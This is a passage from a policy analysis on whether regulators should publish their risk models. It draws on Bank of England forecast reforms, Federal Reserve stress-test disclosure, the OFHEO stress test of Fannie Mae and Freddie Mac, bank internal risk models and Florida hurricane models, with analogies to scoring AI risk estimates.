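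Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England publish alternative scenarios beside its central forecast, give the central forecast less prominence, and report past errors and their causes more fully. He also recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts, which use coloured bands to show how likely different outcomes are, because the committee adjusted the bands with little evidence. He left open whether the Bank should publish its own interest-rate path. His 12 recommendations do not include publishing the code of the Bank's forecasting models.

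The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. It has since started a series of technical papers documenting its staff's models and holds forums where outside experts discuss them, as *The inaugural Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* (Bank of England, 2025) describes. The published forecast used to be the committee's best collective judgement, but it is now a "reasonable baseline" that a majority of the committee accepts. The Bank also released the code and data for its forecast evaluation, so outsiders can rerun the scoring of the forecasts, though not the forecasts themselves.

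In April 2026, after a new energy shock, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast, going further than Bernanke had proposed. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) argues that scenarios can't replace a central forecast, because people need to know what the Bank considers most likely. Taylor also defends fan charts and suggests attaching probabilities to scenarios.

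Taylor has the better argument on accountability. If the Bank publishes three scenarios without saying how likely each one is, almost any outcome is compatible with them. A fan chart can be tested, because the Bank's widest band was supposed to contain the outcome 90% of the time. If outcomes fell outside that band in four years out of ten, readers would know that the Bank had been overconfident. Bernanke may be right that the committee chose the bands badly, but checking that requires scoring them against outcomes.

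### Keeping score

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error. To calculate it, an evaluator squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root of the result. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 percentage points have a plain average of 2, but a root mean squared error of √(18 ÷ 3), or about 2.4.

By this measure, the Bank's typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25, but other forecasters made similar errors. For the worst period, from spring 2021 to autumn 2023, Bernanke found an error of 4.60 for the Bank and 4.67 for the average of a large panel of outside forecasters. Over the whole period from 2015, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.97, so they rose and fell almost together. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts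 remained accurate relative to common benchmarks.

Scoring the forecasts also exposed some weaknesses. The Bank of England found that it had predicted too much unemployment since 2015. A simple statistical method that extrapolates from past unemployment had 0.3 times the Bank's error for the current quarter and 0.8 times its error a year ahead. Changes to the job-support scheme explain part of this, but the Bank also made relatively large errors at other times. Taylor points out that from February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank repeatedly lowered its inflation forecasts and raised its estimates of spare capacity. Anyone could see from the published numbers that the errors ran in one direction, but it took an insider's knowledge to suggest a cause.

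Outsiders also depend on the Bank to explain its errors. Inflation peaked more than eight percentage points above the forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank calculates that energy prices account for about half of the gap and other global factors for most of the rest. To get these figures, staff fed actual energy prices and other data into the models behind the original forecast, then added their own estimate of how much more global export prices had mattered than the models implied. The explanation is plausible, since other central banks made similar errors. But a forecaster that uses its own models and judgement to show that an error was mostly bad luck should expect outsiders to want to rerun the calculation.

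### Could anyone score an AI risk estimate?

Inflation figures arrive every month, while the worst harms that AI regulators worry about may never occur. Suppose one risk model puts the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. The probability of ten years without an attack is 0.99^10, or 90%, under the first model and 0.97^10, or 74%, under the second. Ten years without an attack would therefore favour the first model by only about 1.2 to 1, and it would take about 113 such years to favour it by 10 to 1. Bank stress tests have a similar problem, because the crises they simulate rarely happen.

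Forecasts of frequent, smaller harms are much easier to score. Suppose a risk model predicts 20 serious AI-assisted intrusions a year in some industry and investigators count 35. If the model were right and the intrusions were independent, a count that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so one year would be enough to show that something in the model was wrong. Investigators would need a fixed definition of a serious intrusion, reasonably complete reports from victims, and a way to decide which attacks used AI.

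Evaluators can also score the steps that lead to a rare harm. For example, modelers could attach a date and a range to each factor in the cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues, such as the number of attackers. Experiments can test other steps. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, far fewer novices succeeded than forecasters had predicted. The trial's control group is useful because most AI risk estimates are about how much harm AI *adds*, while crime statistics show only the total. But skill at predicting ordinary intrusions or laboratory results may not carry over to catastrophes, so these scores are only indirect evidence about the estimate regulators care about most.

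A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. If a regulator reports a high risk and developers respond with better safeguards, a year with little harm does not show that the estimate was wrong. Central banks face the same problem when they forecast high inflation and then raise interest rates. The duty in the 1975 act suggests a partial answer. A regulator could state which safeguards its estimate assumes, then recalculate the estimate with the safeguards developers actually used before comparing it with events. The estimate would have to include a number, because nobody can recalculate or score a label such as "high risk" or "below the threshold" on its own.

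Some estimates would be too dangerous to publish immediately. Officials could date them, give a copy to a body that cannot alter it, and publish them later. The Federal Reserve publishes its staff forecasts after about five years. That is a long time in AI, but even a late publication would show what officials believed about an AI model when they let its developer release it.

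## What happened when bank regulators published their stress tests?

Two American regulators have published stress tests in detail, and neither case settles whether publication is wise. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee home loans, published its whole test before using it. Both companies passed until a few months before they collapsed in 2008, mainly because the regulator let the model go out of date. The Federal Reserve kept most of its test for large banks secret until October 2025 and will not set new capital requirements until 2027, so there is still little evidence about whether banks would game a published test.

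Stress tests resemble AI risk models more than inflation forecasts do, because regulators use stress tests to estimate the damage from a hypothetical crisis and decide what a firm must do.

### From an imagined recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Regulators measure capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

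The Federal Reserve starts with a scenario for a severe recession. Staff choose a path for unemployment first, then paths for output and other measures that fit it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). In the 2026 scenario unemployment peaked at 10%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed's models then use each bank's data to project its losses, revenue and capital ratio through the recession. Since 2020 the Fed has used the lowest point on that path to set a "stress capital buffer" for each bank:

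B = (K₀ − K₁) + V

where B is the buffer, K₀ the capital ratio at the start, K₁ the lowest projected ratio, and V a year of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%, and the models project that its capital will fall to $90 billion, or 9%. Its buffer is that 3% drop plus 0.5% for $5 billion of planned dividends. The bank must hold this 3.5%, or $35 billion, on top of a basic minimum of 4.5%. If the Fed changed one equation and the projected loss shrank by $10 billion, the bank could pay its shareholders $10 billion more, so banks care a great deal about the equations.

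### Why a regulator might keep its model secret

In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned that banks with the full stress-test model would take risks in the areas it measured badly. Banks complained that when the model was secret, even their best preparation could end in an unexpected and costly failure. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows when each side is right. Leitner and Williams (2020), an earlier and longer version, sets out the argument step by step.

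A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only its model's estimate, which tends to be higher when the true value is higher. The bank always prefers the risky asset because it does not bear the full cost of a crisis. The regulator wants the bank to buy the risky asset only if its crisis value is high enough. Before the bank decides, the regulator announces the pass mark and whether it will reveal its estimate. A bank that buys the risky asset and fails the test must replace it with the safe one and suffers a further cost, such as a fall in its share price.

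If the regulator keeps its estimate secret, the bank buys the risky asset when

q × u ≥ (1 − q) × c

where q is its chance of passing, u its gain if it passes and c its cost if it fails. A bank with a better asset has a better chance of passing, so fear of failure makes it act on what it knows.

Publishing the test removes a bank's fear of failing it. A bank that knows it will pass buys the risky asset even when it also knows the asset would do badly in a crisis. This is pure gaming, because the bank's better information no longer affects its decision. But if the test is secret and failing has severe consequences, a bank will avoid even good assets rather than risk a wrong estimate.

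An invented example shows how the two problems trade off. Half of all risky assets are good and worth $10 million each to society, and half are bad and cost it $20 million each. The standard test passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad. An easier test passes 95% of the good and 80% of the bad. A bank gains $4 million from an asset that passes. If failing costs it $6 million, it needs a 60% chance of passing before it will buy. A cautious bank, for which failing costs $36 million, needs 90%, and a reckless one, for which failing costs $1 million, needs only 20%. The table gives the average value to society per asset:

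| Regulator's policy | Middling bank (needs 60%) | Cautious bank (needs 90%) | Reckless bank (needs 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish, standard test | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Secret, standard test | $4 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Secret, easier test | −$3.25 million | $4.75 million | −$3.25 million |

When the regulator publishes its test, every bank buys whatever assets will pass. Society gains 0.5 × 80% × $10 million and loses 0.5 × 30% × $20 million, a net gain of $1 million. When the test is secret, the middling bank buys only good assets, which is much better for society. The cautious bank buys nothing if the standard test is kept secret, but the regulator can fix that by making the test easier.

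Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator free to set the pass mark always does better with secrecy than with full publication, because it can lower the mark until the bank stops avoiding good assets. This result can fail when one pass mark has to apply to very different banks. If half the banks in the example are cautious and half are reckless, secrecy yields an average of $0.5 million with the standard test and $0.75 million with the easier one, while publication yields $1 million.

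Partial disclosure can work better than either full disclosure or full secrecy. The regulator could announce its estimate only when it is especially high, so that the bank knows it can invest. A bank that hears nothing infers that its chances are worse and becomes more careful. The drawback is that a bank that knows it can invest will buy even an asset it knows to be bad. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can be worthwhile when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls cost them little. Without disclosure, the regulator would need a very hard test to restrain these banks, and would reject many good investments.

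The theory assumes that the quality of the regulator's estimate is fixed, so it leaves out the main benefit of openness in climate economics, which was that outsiders could find errors and improve the estimates. It also assumes that the bank knows the truth about its assets. An AI developer knows far more than a regulator about how it built an AI model. But it may be unsure whether the model is dangerous, as experts' differing ratings of Claude Mythos 5.1 showed, and secrecy can't make it act on knowledge it doesn't have.

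### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate the two mortgage companies and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test, which took almost a decade to develop. The law required full disclosure, so OFHEO printed the test's scenarios, equations and parameters in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) later used these published details to explain what had gone wrong.

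Each quarter from the third quarter of 2002, OFHEO calculated how much capital each company would need to get through ten years of bad mortgage losses and a sharp rise or fall in interest rates. It then added 30% for management and operations risk. The law required the losses to be reasonably related to the worst that any sizeable group of neighbouring states had suffered. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984.

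Admirers called the test "state of the art". In 2002 the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force, up to the end of June 2008. On 6 September 2008 the government deemed both insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

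Part of this record was unreliable even before the crisis because Fannie Mae's accounts were wrong, a problem unrelated to the model. OFHEO forced the company to correct them in 2005. On the corrected figures, Fannie Mae had fallen short of a separate statutory capital minimum in 2002 and 2003, and had barely enough capital to pass the stress test in 2003.

#### Old parameters, mild scenario

Frame and colleagues focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. They ran OFHEO's published equations with actual house prices and interest rates, so the remaining errors came from the default model, not the scenario. British law had required the Treasury to do a similar exercise with its forecasts since 1975.

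The errors were small from 2002 to 2006, when house prices were mostly rising, but actual defaults then reached four to five times the predicted number. OFHEO's equations predicted that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default within two years, on both the figures for the end of 2007 and those for 2008. About 2.0% defaulted on the 2007 figures and 2.5% on the 2008 figures.

OFHEO had fitted the parameters to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them. In data from before 2000, borrowers who initially owed more than 90% of the home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who owed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were sixteen times as likely. OFHEO also did not add new variables when lending changed. Low-documentation loans, for which lenders did not fully check the borrower's finances, rose from almost none of the companies' new mortgages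 in the data to about 10% in 2003, though better reporting may explain some of the increase.

Re-estimating the same equations every quarter on the latest seven years of data would have cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. Adding credit scores, loan documentation and local unemployment improved the forecasts further. Frame and colleagues then ran the stress test itself with different versions of the model:

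| Version of the test | When it would have revealed too little capital for these mortgages |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's parameters and scenario | Not by mid-2008 |
| Updated parameters, extra variables, OFHEO's scenario | About mid-2007 |
| Updated parameters, extra variables, the actual fall in house prices | End of 2006 |

The last row uses hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. In OFHEO's scenario, prices fell 11% from peak to trough, but they actually fell 18%. Prices also rose for the first ten quarters of the scenario, just when new mortgages become more likely to default. Frame and colleagues do not treat the mild scenario as proof of a bad test, because a scenario harsh enough to guarantee that the companies could never fail might cost more than it was worth.

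They also point out that OFHEO tested only the mortgages that the companies already had, yet loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. In the 1990s, policymakers had debated including future business but decided against it because they would have had to guess how many mortgages the companies would buy and how risky those mortgages would be.

#### Was publication to blame?

This case gives opponents of disclosure only modest support. Frame and colleagues call the duty to disclose "one potential reason" why OFHEO never updated its model. The parameters were part of a published regulation, so changing them would have been cumbersome. But change was possible, since OFHEO issued technical amendments to the rule in December 2006.

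Freddie Mac probably did not fail because it gamed the stress test. From 2003 to 2007, the test's capital requirement was always below 2%, while the simple statutory minimum was between 3% and 4.5%. Freddie Mac had to meet the higher requirement anyway, so it had little reason to game the test.

The case also suggests that outsiders may not catch mistakes in a published model. The equations were public for years, but the companies did not release data on individual loans at the time, so Frame and colleagues had to use a large commercial dataset instead. An outsider in 2006 could have seen that the parameters were old, but would have needed similar data to show how much this mattered.

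OFHEO could have published a procedure for updating the parameters instead of fixed numbers. For example, a rule requiring it to refit the equations every quarter to the latest seven years of loans would have been just as open, and outsiders with the data could have checked each result. The EU's compute threshold has a similar weakness, since no published formula specifies when the Commission should change it or by how much.

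### How the Federal Reserve changed its mind

Until 2018 the Fed described its stress test models only broadly. In 2019, under the policy announced in its *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models*, it began to publish more detail about certain equations and important variables. It also showed how the models worked on hypothetical loan portfolios, as Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) describes. Banks could now see roughly how the Fed would treat a typical loan, but could not calculate their own results.

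Leitner and Williams noticed a risk in this compromise at the time. If banks know only how the Fed will treat a few sample portfolios, they have a reason to hold similar ones. Many banks could then hold the same assets and suffer losses together.

In December 2024 the Fed said it would open the models to public comment, and bank trade groups sued that month for more say. On 24 October 2025 it issued two proposals, one on the models and disclosure process and the other on the scenarios for 2026, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) explains. The Fed released comprehensive documentation of the models with the proposals. It proposed to publish the documentation every year and to invite comments on each year's scenarios and on any material change to the models. It also asked whether to write the models into its regulations, which would have brought it close to OFHEO's arrangement.

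Publication helps the banks, which have a motive for gaming the tests, more than it helps the outsiders who might detect it. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* lets anyone download the scenarios as data files, with the proposed and final versions side by side. But the models also need detailed information about each bank's loans and trades, which banks report to the Fed in confidence. Without that information, a university economist can criticise the published equations but can't reproduce the result for any bank. A bank can put its own portfolio through the equations and work out how to lower its capital requirement.

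#### A year with frozen buffers

In February 2026 the Fed finalized that year's test scenarios, which were substantially similar to its October proposals, and voted to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the delay would let the Fed correct any deficiencies commenters found in its models before using them to calculate new requirements.

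The Fed still ran the test in June, on 32 large banks. Federal Reserve (2026) describes the models as largely unchanged from the previous test. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell less than in any test since the 2020 reform.

#### The final rules

The Federal Reserve (2026) announced the final rules on 30 September. The Board passed them by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules keep the annual comment process and largely follow the proposals (Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙), *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's results from its last two annual tests when it sets the buffer. It chose that date so that the average would include only results from models that had been through public comment.

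The Fed expects the changes to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging each bank's results over two years could produce a reduction of that size even if the models stayed secret. Suppose a bank's test results would set its buffer at 3% for two years and then at 5%. Without averaging, the buffer rises two percentage points at once. With averaging, it rises to 4%, and reaches 5% a year later only if the next result is also 5%. If results vary independently from year to year, averaging two of them halves the typical yearly change.

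### Governor Barr's objections

Michael Barr, a Fed governor, cast the only vote against the final rules. He had made ten objections a year earlier in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). Some are about publishing the models, and others about changes the Board made to them at the same time.

#### Gaming and smaller cushions

Barr expects banks to buy more of the assets whose risks the published models underestimate. Suppose a bank moves $10 billion from loans on which the Fed's models project 6% losses to loans on which they project 3%. This cuts both the projected loss and the capital the bank must hold by $300 million. But if the bank itself expects to lose 6% on the first group and 7% on the second, the losses it expects rise by $100 million. Barr also expects more "window dressing", such as hedges that a bank buys to look safer in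 the test but could not maintain in a real crisis.

Barr notes that the Board acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase, but did not try to estimate how much capital requirements would fall as a result. One Fed official also conceded that publishing draft scenarios could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets, according to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. She thought the frozen buffers reduced that risk for 2026, because banks would gain nothing immediately from doing better in the test.

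The final rules include one possible safeguard. Bao reports that banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. This makes hedging against only one shock less useful, but a bank that knows both in advance can still prepare for both.

Leitner and Williams cite research finding that stress tests affected how much banks lent and how they divided their lending between safe and risky borrowers, even in years when the Fed had revealed little about its models. These changes were not necessarily gaming, since a regulator may want a bank to make fewer risky loans. To identify gaming, researchers would have to show that banks moved towards assets whose risk the models underestimate, and that the banks' actual risk did not fall.

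The Board and Barr partly disagree about whether the same response by banks is good or bad. The Board argues that banks which understand their requirements can plan better and may lend more. Barr predicts that they will cut the extra capital they now hold in case the test goes badly. For the bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, an extra cushion of 1% is $10 billion. If the bank no longer needs that cushion for the test, it can lend more or pay larger dividends, but it will have $10 billion less to absorb losses in a crisis.

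#### Slow updating

Barr also worries that yearly consultation will make the models "ossify" while banks develop new products and risks. Before each test, staff will have to publish the models and scenarios, read the comments and answer them. He considers this unrealistic with present staffing. When the Board froze the capital buffers, he called it the stagnation he had predicted, because requirements would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

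OFHEO's experience makes this the most believable of his objections, but the freeze is weaker evidence than he suggests. It was a temporary step during the change from one system to another. And since the banks did unusually well in the June test, updating their buffers would probably have lowered them on average. Barr counters that the Board had already made several model changes that softened the 2026 test. The Fed understated those changes when it described the models as "largely unchanged".

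Averaging each bank's results over two years will add to the delay caused by consultation. From 2028, half of each result will come from the previous year's test, so if a bank suddenly takes on more risk, its buffer will at first rise by only half as much as it would without averaging.

#### Comments that push only one way

Because banks have little reason to report errors in their favour, Barr expects comments to act as a "one-way ratchet" that only lowers capital requirements. This can happen even if every comment is accurate. Suppose the Fed's models overestimate mortgage losses by $10 billion and underestimate losses on business loans by $10 billion, so the total is right. Banks report only the first error, with good evidence, and the Fed corrects it. The mortgage model is now more accurate, but total projected losses are $10 billion too low.

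Barr's largest estimate is that the Board's own new models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The mortgage model, for example, no longer allows for losses that vary by region, and projected operational losses no longer depend on how severe the recession is. The Board replied that a new model of banks' revenue would largely offset the effect. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model relies on banks' estimates of some of their own income and costs, which gives them a reason to make those estimates optimistic.

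The $115 billion figure leaves out the revenue model, and the Board could have made the same changes in secret, so the figure does not measure the effect of publication. Publication at least lets readers see the changes. It is hard to tell whether comments have since lowered requirements further, because the Fed has not yet set a buffer with the revised models. When it approved the final rules, the Fed also opened a new consultation on how to model banks' non-interest income, part of the area that worried Barr.

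Comments have had some influence. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that Bowman highlighted two provisions of the final framework that came from comments. In a joint letter (SIFMA, 2026), bank trade groups asked the Fed to go further and write the reforms into the text of its regulations, including a duty to give each bank details of its own results every year. After the final vote, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association said that public participation had made the test more accurate and would help banks plan their capital prudently.

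*Bank Stress Testing* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2023) examined whether banks had captured the regulators who ran the tests. Its results suggest that testing served the public interest, but they cover only the years when the models were secret. The researchers had suspected capture partly because the rules were complex and opaque. By that reasoning, publishing the models should make capture harder, unless almost everyone with the resources to study them works for a bank.

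Critics on both sides challenged the FUND climate model, but the Fed can't count on its stress-test models being challenged from both sides. The Fed could pay independent economists to look for places where its models understate losses, and give them controlled access to the banks' data. That would cost little compared with the sums at stake.

#### One model for every bank

Barr also warns of a "model monoculture", in which all banks rely on the same model and so share its blind spots. If a bank mainly needs to pass the Fed's test and can calculate the result exactly, it has less reason to pay for its own risk models. Banks may also crowd into assets for which the Fed's models project low losses, so one modelling error could hurt many of them at once.

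Suppose ten banks each have their own model, and each model has a 10% chance of missing the danger in a new kind of loan. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten banks miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 10%. Real models are never fully independent, since banks hire similar people and learn from the same past crises, so the benefit of variety is much smaller than in this example.

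Even when the Fed's models were secret, it applied the same set to every bank, so an error in them affected every bank's requirement. Publishing the models also lets banks copy them. US law partly addresses this problem by requiring the biggest banks to run their own stress tests too. But the Fed requires them to use its scenarios, so they will all overlook any danger that the scenarios leave out. AI regulators could face the same problem if they published one risk model and developers stopped building their own.

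#### No way back

A regulator can delay publishing a model, but it can't undo publication. Barr complains that the Fed released the full details of its models in the same week that it asked for comments on whether to release them. Even if the comments had persuaded the Fed that the drawbacks were too great, the banks would already have had the models, and the Fed could have restored secrecy only by changing them substantially.

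The Fed could have moved more cautiously by publishing one model first, perhaps the one for credit cards, and waiting two or three years to see whether banks shifted towards the loans it treated leniently. That would have given both sides the evidence on gaming that they lack. An AI regulator has even more reason to publish in stages, because it cannot take back a published test question that helps someone make a weapon, whereas it can replace a risk model that developers have learned to game.

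#### Should the test set requirements at all?

Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, thinks both sides are trying to preserve the wrong use of stress tests. He argues, Bao reports, that the Fed should stop using an "increasingly hollow" exercise to set capital requirements and instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make them fix problems.

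The proposal is attractive because a bank has a strong claim to see the calculation behind a binding requirement, but a much weaker claim to know in advance where an examiner will look for trouble. The Fed official who conceded that early scenarios could encourage balance-sheet changes similarly suggested that the Fed add exploratory scenarios covering a wider range of shocks. But the Fed would still need some way to set capital requirements, and a simpler public formula would also miss some risks, which banks could exploit. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a formula of that kind alongside their stress test, and although it usually required more capital than the test did, that capital still wasn't enough.

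## What happens when firms, vendors or a few experts own the model?

The Federal Reserve writes its own stress-test models, so banks may game them but can't choose the equations. Under many other rules, regulated firms build the model themselves or buy it from a vendor. German banks that used internal models to set their capital requirements underestimated how often borrowers would default. Florida and California let vendors keep much of their hurricane and wildfire models secret, and both states have decided to pay for public models. AI developers are in much the same position as the German banks, because in Europe and California they write the tests and risk models that regulators rely on.

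### German banks and their borrowers

The international banking rules called Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks choose between two ways of calculating their risk-weighted assets. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company almost always counted at full value, however safe the company was. Under the internal approach, the bank estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula converted that estimate into a risk weight. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold. Regulators allowed this because they wanted capital to reflect risk and expected banks to know their borrowers well.

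Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined the results. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose the internal approach. Supervisors approved the models for one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank could have some loans under each approach. The banks estimated default chances for both groups, but an estimate affected capital only once the loan's portfolio had moved to the internal approach. The two groups looked like this between 2008 and 2012:

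| | Estimate set the bank's capital | Estimate did not yet set it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight under the internal formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

So the banks reported less risk on the loans that defaulted more often, yet charged those borrowers higher interest rates, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. In a rough calculation, Behn and colleagues found that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under the internal approach by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The financial crisis can't explain the low risk estimates, because the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

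The averages could still mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same company in the same year. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two banks, and only the first bank's estimate affects how much capital that bank must hold. If the first bank puts the chance of default at 0.9% and the second at 1.2%, the first bank's estimate is 25% lower. Across the data, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the required capital by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower chances of default for the same company.

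The bias was hard to see in any one decision. Banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the internal approach. The problem was worse in new lending. Under the internal approach, banks underestimated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues think banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and do not allege fraud. They found a wider gap between capital and losses where banks had more parameters to estimate.

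Supervisors had approved all of these models, and banks first had to show that they had used them internally for at least three years. But after approving a method, supervisors still have to watch what firms do with it once money depends on its results.

### American banks rating the same loans

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one company together. American regulators collect the largest banks' risk estimates for these loans, so they can compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied 14,870 loans and 15 banks from 2010 to 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the loan. If three banks put the chance of default at 0.5%, 0.7% and 1.1%, the median is 0.7%, and the banks differ from it by −0.2, 0 and +0.4 percentage points.

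One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and across whole loan portfolios their estimates were as much as one percentage point below those of banks with plenty of capital. Cutting an estimate by less than that, from 1.5% to 0.8%, lowers the typical loan's risk weight from 90% to 75% and the capital it requires by a sixth.

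Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that its risk estimates tended to fall relative to other banks' when its own capital ratio fell, which suggests that optimism alone doesn't explain the low estimates of banks with little capital. The pattern was stronger for private companies, about which there is less public information to contradict a bank's estimates. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that those banks priced loans using information they left out of their reports. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reached the same conclusion.

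The American evidence is weaker than the German in one respect, because Plosser and Santos compared banks with each other rather than with actual defaults, so the low estimates could in principle have been the accurate ones. Some of the banks were also in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that estimates differed widely across nine large American banks, but that only a few banks were consistently high or low. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from honest uncertainty, with bias adding to it.

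The researchers needed estimates for individual borrowers, so publishing the banks' models would not have been enough to reveal any of this. The German data came from the central bank's loan register. The Federal Reserve processed the American data internally and kept the banks' names secret. Controlled access worked, but slowly. A version of the German study was circulating by 2014, seven years after the rules took effect.

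### Florida's confidential hurricane reviews

Banks have an incentive to use models that underestimate risk, because they can then hold less capital. Insurers that want a regulator to approve higher premiums have the opposite incentive.

Most insurers buy these models from vendors. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, they realized that a short record of past claims was a poor guide to future losses and turned to catastrophe models. Such a model simulates a large number of possible storms, estimates the wind at each insured building, and converts the wind into damage and then into claims. The expected yearly loss on a building is

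L = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + …

where each p is the yearly chance of one storm and each d is the loss that storm would cause. Suppose a house faces a 2% chance of a storm that does $50,000 of damage and a 0.5% chance of one that does $300,000. Its expected loss is $1,000 + $1,500 = $2,500 a year. If another vendor puts the chance of the severe storm at 0.7%, the expected loss is $3,100, which is 24% more. A few decades of weather records could hardly show which vendor is right.

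Florida's legislature created a commission in 1995 to judge hurricane loss models. Under the Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025), insurers must use methods that the commission has accepted and may not adjust them. The commission has 12 members, including the state's insurance consumer advocate, an insurer's actuary and five professors from state universities.

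The vendors refused to explain their trade secrets at public meetings, where competitors could listen. According to a Florida Senate analysis of the law, they reasoned that if a vendor published everything about its model, others could replicate it and the model would lose all its value. So the commission sends a team of experts to inspect each model at the vendor's offices, then discusses the secret parts in a closed meeting, but votes in public. At the closed meeting, the vendor hands out numbered copies of its presentation and collects them before anyone leaves.

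The public also gets a long written submission for each accepted model. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) specifies what the submission must contain. If the commission wants one vendor to publish something new, it asks all vendors for the same information so that none is at a competitive disadvantage. A vendor that finds an error must explain when and how it found the error, why the error happened, and how it will prevent similar ones.

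The commission revises its standards every two years, which protects it from the mistake of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator, which never updated its parameters. Vendors had until 1 November 2026 to submit models under the latest standards, and the commission plans to vote on those models between May and July 2027.

The commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, because no simulation can match known facts exactly. That definition is reasonable when severe storms are rare, but an accepted model may still be wrong about hurricanes. It also means that a homeowner who doubts a premium has to trust the experts who saw the model.

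#### Why the state paid for another model

Even when the commission had approved a model, Florida's insurance regulator had trouble judging individual requests for higher premiums, because vendors gave insurers the loss estimates but generally little about the assumptions behind them. Lawmakers authorized the public model in 2000 to solve this problem, according to OPPAGA's *Steps Could Be Taken* (2011), a review of the model's funding by the legislature's research office. Florida International University and its partners built the model, and the commission accepted it in 2007.

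The researchers describe the public model's assumptions and methods in technical reports and journal articles. The regulator sends the university an insurer's policy data, the university runs the model, and officials compare the result with the private model's. Officials requested 62 of these runs in fiscal year 2010–11. If an insurer's chosen model gives $3,100 for a house and the public model gives $2,500, the difference gives officials a reason to ask about the severe storm.

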